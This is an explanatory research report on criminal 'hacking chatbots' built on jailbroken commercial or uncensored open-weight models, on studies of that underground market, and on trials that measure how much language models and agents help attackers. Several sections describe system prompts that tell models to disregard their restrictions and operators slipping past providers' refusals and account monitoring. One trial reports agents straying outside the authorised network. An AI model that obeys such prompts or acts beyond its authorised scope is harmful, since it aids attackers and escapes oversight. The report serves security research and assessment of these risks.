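Xanthorox is the best-documented case because the provider of its base model confirmed the finding. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and described it as a custom-built model on dedicated servers that didn't depend on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. He said it was for penetration testing and security research and threatened to ban customers who used it for phishing.

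Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked it for a program that would run a concealed payload and a tool to disguise web scripts. They judged the code readable, well commented and effective in both cases. A criminal could have used it directly or built on it.

Xanthorox did badly at almost everything else the researchers tried. It could not search the internet, and the switch for turning on web access produced an error. It lacked information about reasonably recent software vulnerabilities and had no stolen data. The researchers didn't try to make phishing sites, because the developer would have closed their account. They also couldn't test a more expensive version that supposedly turned requests into ready-to-run malware, so they relied on a demonstration video.

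The chatbot revealed its system prompt as soon as the researchers asked for it. The text stayed consistent over several attempts, and the chatbot sometimes produced it without being asked. Part of the prompt gave the chatbot a flirtatious female personality, which the researchers found more annoying than useful. Another part instructed the model to disregard its restrictions. This made the researchers suspect that the developer had not built and hosted his own model, because he would not need such an instruction if he had.

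When the researchers asked about the base model, the chatbot repeatedly named Gemini Pro, one of Google's commercial models. It also said it could handle 72,000 tokens at once, from which they inferred that it was Gemini Pro 1.0. That looks doubtful, since Google's published limit for that version was about 32,000. But using any version of Gemini would contradict the developer's claim that the product was self-hosted, because Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure and calls its downloadable models "Gemma".

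Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which replied that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its policies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, reported that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a custom AI. Its developer had connected these products using open-source software. Google did not name the other commercial models.

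Google disabled all the accounts it had identified as belonging to Xanthorox, along with Xanthorox's projects in AI Studio, Google's service for building applications on Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not report whether this shut Xanthorox down. If the other providers did nothing, the developer could have kept using their models.

A provider's records are much better evidence than anything a chatbot can be persuaded to reveal, because they show which account sent which messages. Google's records also show that at least some of Xanthorox's use got past Gemini's refusals and Google's other checks. Google hasn't published how long this went on, or how many of the requests Gemini refused.

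Google's monitoring may have limited Xanthorox even before the accounts were closed. Sancho and colleagues speculate that the developer left out web access because browsing malicious sites or collecting data in bulk might have attracted Google's attention. That would explain why a product for hackers lacked such a useful feature.

### What investigators found in the sellers' code

Investigators don't have to rely on a chatbot's answers if they can get the software around it. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, got this software for a service called Kriminal. The seller advertised the service on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

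Anyone who opened Kriminal's website also downloaded the code that ran its pages. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that this code listed Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. It described Grok as the main model for all chats. Other requests went to models from Mistral and Meta through a company that resells access to many models. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents but didn't show how Kriminal accessed it.

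ThreatDown then questioned the chatbot, whose replies identified it as Grok 4, included a system prompt meant to weaken refusals, and correctly named the company that supplied its web search. ThreatDown treats these replies as only suggestive, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats Grok as the best-supported part of the finding, since both the code and the chatbot's replies pointed to it, and Claude as less certain, since it appeared only in the code.

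The code listed versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. The operators may have changed models without updating the list, or the chatbot may have given the wrong version. Either way, the link to xAI is hard to explain unless the operators were paying for Grok.

ThreatDown investigated who supplied Kriminal but reported no test of the exploit-writing and fraud features on the price list. The operators were clearly breaking xAI's acceptable use policy, which prohibits both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When ThreatDown's research came out on 19 August 2026, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts.

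Any of Kriminal's many suppliers could disrupt it, but ThreatDown argues that depending on so many also makes the service resilient. The payment company and the web host can see payments and traffic without knowing what they are for. An AI provider is better placed to tell, because it receives the requests themselves.

The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University analysed the leaked source code of another underground hacking chatbot, Kommersant reported in December 2026 (*В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*). The chatbot ran on an open-weight Mistral model. Its system prompt instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions, and its answers drew on publicly available cybersecurity articles.

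The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but the source code showed that the seller had made up both features. Someone who tested the chatbot without seeing the code might have concluded that they were broken or reserved for more expensive subscriptions. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid.

### Luciferus

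Sophos, another security company, found an advertisement for Luciferus on an underground forum on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters and answered requests without moral restrictions. Sophos could not verify the model's size or the seller's other claims about performance and privacy (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*).

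Sophos tested Luciferus, but Markovic describes only one request. The researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. It replied with the source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows only that the chatbot didn't refuse.

Sophos thinks Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but has "low confidence" in this. Markovic doesn't explain what pointed to Qwen. If it is Qwen, the model came with only one safeguard, Alibaba's refusal training, which someone must have removed or bypassed.

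The seller may not have had to do this himself. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". Most people who download these models are presumably not criminals, but the large selection makes it harder to identify the model behind a criminal service. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that this difficulty has held back research on the subject.

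The summary of Sophos's post *Devil's advocate?* presents the lack of safeguards as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. That may be right, but one untested program is little evidence for it. A beginner who couldn't write a trojan might also be unable to fix one that didn't work.

### DIG AI

DIG AI is a chatbot that is free to access on Tor, a network that hides the locations of its users and websites. The security company Resecurity first identified it on 29 September 2025 and described it in a report that December (Paganini, 2025, *DIG AI*).

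Resecurity tested the product much more widely than Sophos tested Luciferus. Its analysts prompted it with lists of terms about explosives, drugs, fraud and other restricted subjects, according to the company's text in Help Net Security's *DIG AI*. The chatbot wrote malware, including scripts that maintain hidden access to vulnerable web applications. Resecurity considered the output good enough for real attacks. It didn't publish how many requests it made, how many succeeded or how it judged the results, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

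The evidence about DIG AI's base model is much weaker. Its operator, who uses the name "Pitch", announced that the service was based on "ChatGPT Turbo". Red Hot Cyber reports that the claim applied to only one of three available models. OpenAI has sold models called GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the operator could have meant either.

Some of Resecurity's observations fit poorly with a service that simply passes messages to OpenAI. DIG AI took three to five minutes to disguise a large piece of code, which Resecurity attributed to limited computing resources. This delay seems more consistent with a model running on the operator's own hardware, although a queue of users could also cause it. Resecurity also found that DIG AI could produce illegal images, so at least part of the service must have used something other than a text model.

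In October 2026, *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) still described the product as an uncensored dark-web tool. No published test appears to have confirmed the operator's claim about ChatGPT Turbo, so it is unclear which safeguard failed. If the claim is true, OpenAI's refusals and account monitoring both failed, but if DIG AI runs on an open-weight model, OpenAI was not involved.

For some products, the only public evidence is the seller's marketing. In August 2026 the security company Trellix described how the seller of MessiahGPT was marketing it for ransomware, phishing kits and malware (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*).

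### Whether sellers need commercial models

The firms disagree about which kind of base model suits sellers better. Sancho and colleagues argue that models on private hardware still can't match the major providers' models, so sellers have little choice but to use jailbroken commercial ones. Sophos considers Luciferus, which runs on a private copy of a model, the more stable kind of product, because a jailbreak may stop working when the provider changes its model.

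ReliaQuest, a security company that follows underground forums, says forum users increasingly prefer open-weight models. They still want commercial models for higher-quality answers and deep research, but tighter safeguards have made those models less reliable for criminal purposes. Open-weight models are more predictable, and no provider can end the session. They are also improving. Open-weight models now achieve results comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, according to an estimate in the Russian study reported by Kommersant.

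The products in this section include both kinds, but there are too few to show a trend. If ReliaQuest is right, commercial providers' safeguards are having an effect, but partly by sending criminals to models without them. How much this protects anyone depends on how much worse the open-weight models are at the tasks criminals want done.

### Selection, commercial interest and missing victims

All these firms sell protection against cyberattacks, and sometimes they advertise it in the same article. Simonovich's study ends with a list of Cato products for defending against attacks, and Sancho and colleagues mention a Trend Micro product that filters messages to and from chatbots. This commercial interest is a reason for caution when a firm calls a hacking chatbot dangerous without publishing its tests. It is less of a concern when the finding makes the threat look smaller, as when Trend Micro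 concluded that Xanthorox was "somewhat underwhelming".

The firms also choose which products to examine, and those with sinister names or bold advertisements are more likely to attract their attention. Nobody has drawn a random sample of hacking chatbots, so these cases can't show what share of such chatbots run on Grok, or what share work at all. Each examination describes a product at one moment, and an operator who rents several models, as Kriminal's did, could later switch between them without customers noticing.

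Cato, Trend Micro, ThreatDown and Sophos don't identify anyone who was attacked with the help of the products they examined. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in its incident database, nevertheless classifies Cato's findings as "realized harm", on the grounds that criminals were using the chatbots to write phishing emails and malicious code. Cato's study contains no evidence that customers used the chatbots to attack people, though they may well have. The only phishing emails and scripts in the study are ones that Simonovich requested himself.

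Better evidence would have to come from the attackers. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held conversations with AI, stolen passwords and 46 versions of the software that the affiliates used to encrypt victims' files. Investigators can use records like these to compare what criminals asked a chatbot for with what they then did.

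## Studies of the underground market for hacking chatbots

Security firms or journalists drew attention to WormGPT, Xanthorox and Luciferus by examining each one individually. Other researchers have tried to study the whole market by counting advertisements, buying products and reading forum discussions about them. The market appears to be growing rapidly, judging by the advertisements, but the forum discussions suggest that few customers benefit much from what they buy.

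### The first systematic study

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious chatbots. Sellers often posted the same product more than once, so the 25 listings covered 14 services.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised access by email as soon as the payment cleared, but received nothing. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked and refused to sell it.

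Lin and colleagues found 198 of the 212 malicious chatbots in their study (93%) on two public websites, with 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Anyone can configure a chatbot on these sites and publish it, much as in OpenAI's store.

That count uses a lenient definition, under which a chatbot was malicious if it gave even one usable answer. The researchers searched the platforms by keyword and kept chatbots whose descriptions a program had flagged as "not safe for work". They then asked these chatbots for malware, phishing emails and phishing websites, sending each request three times.

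The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, against 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. These figures don't establish heavy criminal use, because a filter for unsuitable content would also pick up general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the users may have wanted sexual role-play and never asked for malware.

### What buyers got for their money in 2023

Lin and colleagues identified the base models behind seven of the nine services they obtained. For some, they could read the source code or the hosting platform's page for the chatbot. For three, they trained a classifier to identify which of six candidate models had produced a text, and its results matched other evidence, such as model names in the network traffic. The other two services relied on jailbreak prompts, which their sellers offered for a small sum in a forum's own currency.

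The table shows how the seven services performed. The code column gives the share of answers to malware requests that contained code a computer could compile or interpret without errors. The email column gives the share of answers to phishing requests that were readable and got past a spam filter. The email figures are based on only about 15 answers per service.

| Service | Advertised price | Base model | Usable code | Usable phishing emails |
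|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open-weight) | 21% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |

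Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, was among the most expensive services and failed at nearly everything. The researchers report no jailbreak prompt for it, so its customers were apparently getting GPT-3.5 with its refusals in place.

The three services built on GPT-3.5 gave very different results. XXXGPT produced code of any kind in 14% of its answers, BadGPT in 35% and EscapeGPT in 78%, most likely because EscapeGPT's jailbreak got past GPT-3.5's refusals more often. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT ran on older Davinci models, which answered such requests without a jailbreak.

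Code that runs may still be useless in an attack. Two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had evaded antivirus tools and judged 26 of them capable of harm. But when the researchers asked the services for code to exploit two publicly documented vulnerabilities, none of the 22 programs that ran could do it. Many only printed a description of the vulnerability or downloaded a web page about it. On a training platform with deliberately insecure software, seven of 39 programs succeeded.

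The chatbots' phishing emails were also less convincing than those criminals already had. Lin and colleagues showed a mix of emails to 83 people recruited online, who recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. The participants were on their guard and also flagged more than a third of the genuine emails as phishing. The researchers had removed sender addresses and links, which people often rely on to spot a fake.

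### How the market has changed since then

The market has changed since the researchers collected these results. OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still available. The public platforms changed less. Months after the researchers reported the chatbots, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still there.

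Base models are much more capable than they were in 2023, so the failed exploits from that year are weak evidence of what a current product could do. Sellers still rent mainstream models, as ThreatDown (2026) found when it traced the suppliers of several active services, but they now also have many more open-weight models to choose from.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, searched three forums for those open-weight models, using 1,124 keywords taken from the names of models without refusals. It found 32 relevant listings among 16,106. About two-thirds of the 32 promoted finished applications. In the rest, forum members explained how to set up such a model at home, which would save readers the subscription fee. The search could find only listings that named a model, and sellers rarely name one.

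### What forum members say about hacking chatbots

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, holds a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used it to study whether cybercriminals were adopting AI. They used keywords such as "GPT" and "Claude" to select 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. A program grouped the threads by topic. Two of the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

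Forum members showed plenty of interest in hacking chatbots but described little practical use. Most of the discussion consisted of requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and excited posts from people who had got a chatbot to talk about something illegal. Some members complained that the products couldn't write working code without expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used the chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools.

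Discussion of hacking chatbots also fell from early 2024, though sellers advertised new ones on most of the major forums until late that year. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Forum members talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models, and by late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, on which jailbreaks keep working, but found them slower and less capable.

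Hughes and colleagues take these complaints as evidence that safeguards on mainstream models work. Anyone determined enough can still get around them, but the effort and expense make large-scale misuse harder. Their argument is fairly persuasive because forum members had no reason to flatter AI companies.

The study also suggests why hacking chatbots might disappoint even if they never refused. Most cybercriminals write little code. They buy or copy ready-made scripts and spend their time on customers, payments and avoiding detection. A beginner who can already download a working tool gains little from a chatbot that writes a worse one. Skilled programmers found AI useful, but mostly for ordinary programming that a mainstream model would help with anyway.

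When the researchers extended the sample to 10 July 2026, they found that many forum members had adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming since January. Members still used it mainly for routine work, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate. Members were also defrauding each other more, often by pretending to resell access to Claude.

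The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join. Professional groups may discuss their methods privately, and someone with a profitable technique has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if a technique worked, people would soon sell tools and guides based on it, and the study found hardly any. This seems right for tools that amateurs would buy, but it is less convincing for a ransomware group that develops its own software and has no wish to sell it.

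The researchers' counts may also be too low, because in a check on six forum boards devoted to AI, the topic-sorting program failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. Their conclusions about usefulness depend more on the threads they read themselves than on the counts.

Other sources agree that mainstream models are popular. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that forum members regularly compare models and trade jailbreaks, and that hackers are still more likely to use models such as Claude than open-source ones. The security company Flashpoint (2026) emphasises open-source models more, and says criminals increasingly run them themselves. Criminals who use either kind of model would have less need for a specialised hacking chatbot.

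### Advertisements in 2026

Security companies that monitor advertisements describe a booming market. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers products its researchers saw on offer in the first half of the year, including MessiahGPT and APEX AI.

MessiahGPT's seller offers 50 free questions and then charges from $8 a month. The advertisement says the model was trained from scratch without any concept of harm, and promises complete ransomware, phishing kits and much else. Trellix confirmed that the service was online but could not verify the technical claims. The training claim is hard to believe because training a competitive model from scratch is very expensive, and Hughes and colleagues think essentially nobody in the underground could do it at the level of the leading companies.

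APEX AI's seller advertises that a customer can enter an organisation's web address and receive a complete plan for attacking it with ransomware. Each buyer runs a private copy, beyond any AI provider's control. Trellix says it can't tell whether the product consistently works as advertised. Potential buyers responded within a day, which shows interest but not that anyone was satisfied.

A possibly related seller offered a service called APEX-AI for $100 a month. The advertisement was unusually modest, describing the product as ordinary AI with "no magic" and warning that serious work would require skill. The seller also released a program that exploited a known flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression tool, and said that APEX-AI had written it. That is more evidence than most sellers provide, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work the AI did.

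ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) reports an advertisement for Apex AI, dated 12 April, on yet another forum. A company that counts advertisements could easily record one product three times.

Trellix also found a trade in access to mainstream models. One buyer offered between 50 cents and $35 for stolen Claude login sessions, depending on the subscription type and remaining usage allowance. Claude's refusals still apply in a stolen session, but account monitoring and identity checks point to the account's owner instead of the person using it. The trade also suggests demand for Claude itself, since buyers would have little reason to pay for a stolen session if a cheap hacking chatbot worked as well.

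Trellix concludes that the products it describes are "in active use". For MessiahGPT and APEX AI, its published evidence is mainly advertisements, a working website and replies from interested buyers. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, is more cautious, noting that there is little independent verification of what GhostGPT, a chatbot sold through Telegram, and many similar tools can do.

### What Halcyon's growth figure counts

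Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, searched Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets for posts about AI tools. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that the number of posts rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, spoke about the growth of these tools at a London conference in June.

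The percentage is based on the number of posts, not the number of products, buyers or attacks, and hacking chatbots are only one of the four categories of tool that Halcyon included. The starting figure of 38 is so small that a few sellers could have produced much of the increase by posting the same advertisement in many places. In the 2023 study, one seller was responsible for 11 of the 25 listings.

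The totals depend heavily on what is counted. Flashpoint recorded more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 million a month. That is roughly 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February, but the two figures could both be correct because Flashpoint included discussion as well as advertising.

Halcyon's increase is also compatible with the Cambridge finding that forum members have lost interest in hacking chatbots. Sellers may be advertising harder to customers who are less willing to buy, and some of the new posts probably come from people who aren't selling anything.

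### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

In an analysis released in December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined one chatbot's leaked source code and concluded that sellers were passing off ordinary language models as specialised hacking AI. Access cost between $60 and $700, according to Kommersant. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) describes the buyers as novices and puts ordinary subscriptions to AI services at $20 to $50 a month.

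The evidence is the source code of that one service, which lacked the network scanning and self-altering viruses it advertised. The code can't show how many other sellers do the same. The finding is plausible for the wider market because BadGPT's customers seem to have had a similar experience in 2023, and buyers of an illegal product can't easily complain or get their money back.

A relabelled model can still be harmful. The leaked service ran on an open-weight Mistral model that could presumably still write a phishing email. Its customers paid for a model they could have downloaded for free, but that doesn't protect the people they attack.

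### How researchers could measure use

An advertisement costs almost nothing to post, so it shows only that someone hopes to make a sale. Sellers exaggerate, security companies repeat the exaggerations in their warnings, and the publicity attracts new sellers. This is how the name WormGPT has remained in use after the original product ended.

Payments are better evidence because they cost the buyer money. Lin and colleagues traced two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses and found 84 payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This shows real demand, but the period runs five weeks past WormGPT's closure, and the researchers themselves had paid without getting access. Some buyers therefore probably paid for a product they never used.

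Leaked customer records can show how many people paid for a hacking chatbot. Only about 5% of registered users had paid for the service that Positive Technologies and ITMO examined. That amounted to a couple of hundred customers, roughly the number that WormGPT's maker claimed. Two services are too few to generalise from, but both figures are far below the thousands of people who join such products' channels.

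To find out what customers do with a chatbot, researchers need its conversations, which operators, AI providers and sometimes investigators hold. They would also have to match the chatbot's answers to an actual attack. Lin and colleagues looked for such matches by comparing the output of the 2023 services with malware reports, 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing websites, but found none. Because a chatbot's wording varies, an email that a criminal had generated with the same service would probably not have matched either. It would be more reliable to recover a chatbot's logs from an attacker's computer and compare them with the files left on the victim's.

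## Experiments on how much language models help attackers

Records of real attacks rarely show what the attacker could have managed without a chatbot. Experiments estimate the difference by giving two groups the same practice targets and letting only one group use a language model. Researchers have run a few such trials since 2024, all with mainstream models. No published trial appears to have tested a product sold as a hacking GPT.

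### What counts as uplift

Researchers can express uplift as a difference in success rates. If 20% of people complete an attack using search engines and their own knowledge, and 35% of similar people complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers can also express uplift as a difference in speed.

How much a language model helps attackers in an experiment depends on what the comparison group may use. Someone thinking of buying a hacking GPT can already use ordinary chatbots, so the product might help them much more than a search engine would, but no more than ChatGPT.

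People worry about uplift for three reasons. Novices might carry out attacks they couldn't before, which would increase the number of attackers. Experts might work faster and so attack more targets. Or a model might do nearly all the work itself, so that a few people could run many attacks at once. A model could have any one of these effects without the others.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks attacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. These estimates are organised guesses by human experts and by language models simulating experts. Trials with people provide measurements, though often imprecise ones.

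### Why a small trial can miss a large effect

Imagine a trial with 30 people in each group, in which 20% of the comparison group and 35% of the group with a model complete an attack. The measured uplift is 15 points, but part of that may be luck, since one group may happen to contain more capable people. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated so that it would contain the true uplift in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here it is approximately

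0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 30 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 30) = 0.15 ± 0.22,

or from −7 to +37 points.

The interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no statistically significant uplift. But it also includes both a slight drop in the success rate and a 37-point gain, which would nearly triple it. A headline saying that the model doesn't help attackers would therefore be unjustified.

If the true success rates were 20% and 35%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To find it 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly 135 to 140 people in each group, which is a lot to recruit for a task that takes hours and requires at least some technical knowledge.

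### Trials with chatbots

Meta ran an early trial of Llama 3 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. The trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), involved 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice target with search engines but no language model, then an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining greater control of a machine.

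With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that results varied so much from person to person that the trial could detect only large effects.

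Everyone also worked without Llama first, so people may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Other influences may have hidden a benefit. Some sessions may have run into participants' meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers. The trial is decent evidence that Llama 3 didn't turn novices into competent attackers within an hour, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

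The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each simulating an attack from beginning to end.

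On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical experience. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

An uplift of 18 points would still matter a great deal if it were real. Even if all 157 people had attempted a single task, with success rates like those in the invented example, the margin of error would have been about 14 points either way, and the margin for novices alone must be wider. The harder chains also provide little evidence about uplift, because nearly everybody failed them. They show only that help from the models of the time wasn't enough for most people to succeed.

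The novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, but didn't help equally at every later stage. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, if AI helped some weaker novices to finish slowly, it would understate how much time AI saved the others.

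Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards in place. A hacking GPT that rarely refused might have helped more, but the trial had no group with an unrestricted model, so it didn't measure how much refusals reduced the uplift.

### What changed when the model could act

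The participants in the RAND trial used chatbots, so they had to carry out the attack themselves and tell the chatbot what happened. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, running on two models available in April 2026.

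Claude Code solved every challenge in less than an hour each, at a total cost of under $20. People given up to eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers wrote plain instructions containing no real security knowledge and otherwise did little more than deal with stuck processes.

The researchers operated the agent themselves, so the study didn't test novices. But if the instructions required no expertise, a novice who could install the software probably wouldn't have done much worse. One model also built on another's progress on a target, so not every attempt started from scratch. The models were better than those in the original trial and were also allowed to act, so the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

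A trial published in November 2026 gave people an agent and found a large benefit. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a practice network.

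| | With the agent (20 people) | Without a language model (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 | 3 |
| People who tested something out of bounds | 15 | 2 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent both scored higher and had more findings, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This trial was smaller than Meta's or RAND's, but the effect was large enough to detect. Applying the formula from the invented example to the share of people who reached the internal network gives an uplift of 50 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 24 to 76.

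Every participant in both groups broke into the outermost part of the network, so most of them probably had some skill already. The trial is therefore better evidence about people with experience than about complete beginners. The agent was also no substitute for exceptional ability, since the best individual score came from someone working without it. Participants without the agent made 16 findings that nobody with it made, and 11 of those were in the two most serious categories.

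The researchers chose the DeepSeek model partly because it seldom raised safety objections that interrupted authorised testing. A more capable model might have produced less uplift if it refused more often.

### How much human labour remains

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a human partner. It made 22 findings and scored 76, better than the average participant in either group, but it didn't get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and the agent achieved more together than either did alone. That may be true, but a single run is weak evidence for it, because 7 of the 20 people using the same agent also failed to get into that network.

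Those 20 people intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 86.8% of the 159 people who used language models for penetration testing said they still had to intervene to some extent. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of the most capable security models from Anthropic and OpenAI similarly found that the models might still need considerable expertise to work well.

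These accounts describe how people worked with the agents, which isn't quite the same as how much help the agents needed. More than a fifth of the interventions that Yu and colleagues recorded restricted or stopped what the agent was doing. Agents often strayed outside the authorised part of the network, which a penetration tester has to prevent but a criminal may not care about.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 players who used an AI assistant in a live hacking contest. It mainly examines how they worked with the assistant and how their trust in it changed, so it provides little evidence of how much the assistant improved their performance.

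### What models can do alone

Tests without human participants are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they are directly relevant to concerns about attacks that need little human labour. In 2024, Wan and colleagues ran Llama 3 as an agent 85 times against a deliberately vulnerable machine, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

AISI has tested models on security tasks since 2023. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a February estimate that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. Mythos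 Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, so AISI's tests could no longer establish its limit.

These results came from runs with a deliberately low cap on how much text a model could process. AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the computing budget that testers typically allow. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. A patient attacker with money to spend may therefore get more from a model than its test scores suggest.

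AISI also runs models against simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take an expert around 20 hours. In a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The two best finished the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

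A real company would be a harder target. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access, contains a route that its designers know will work, and has no defenders watching for intruders, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. These tests show that several models could attack a small, badly defended network by themselves, but not how they would fare against an alert security team.

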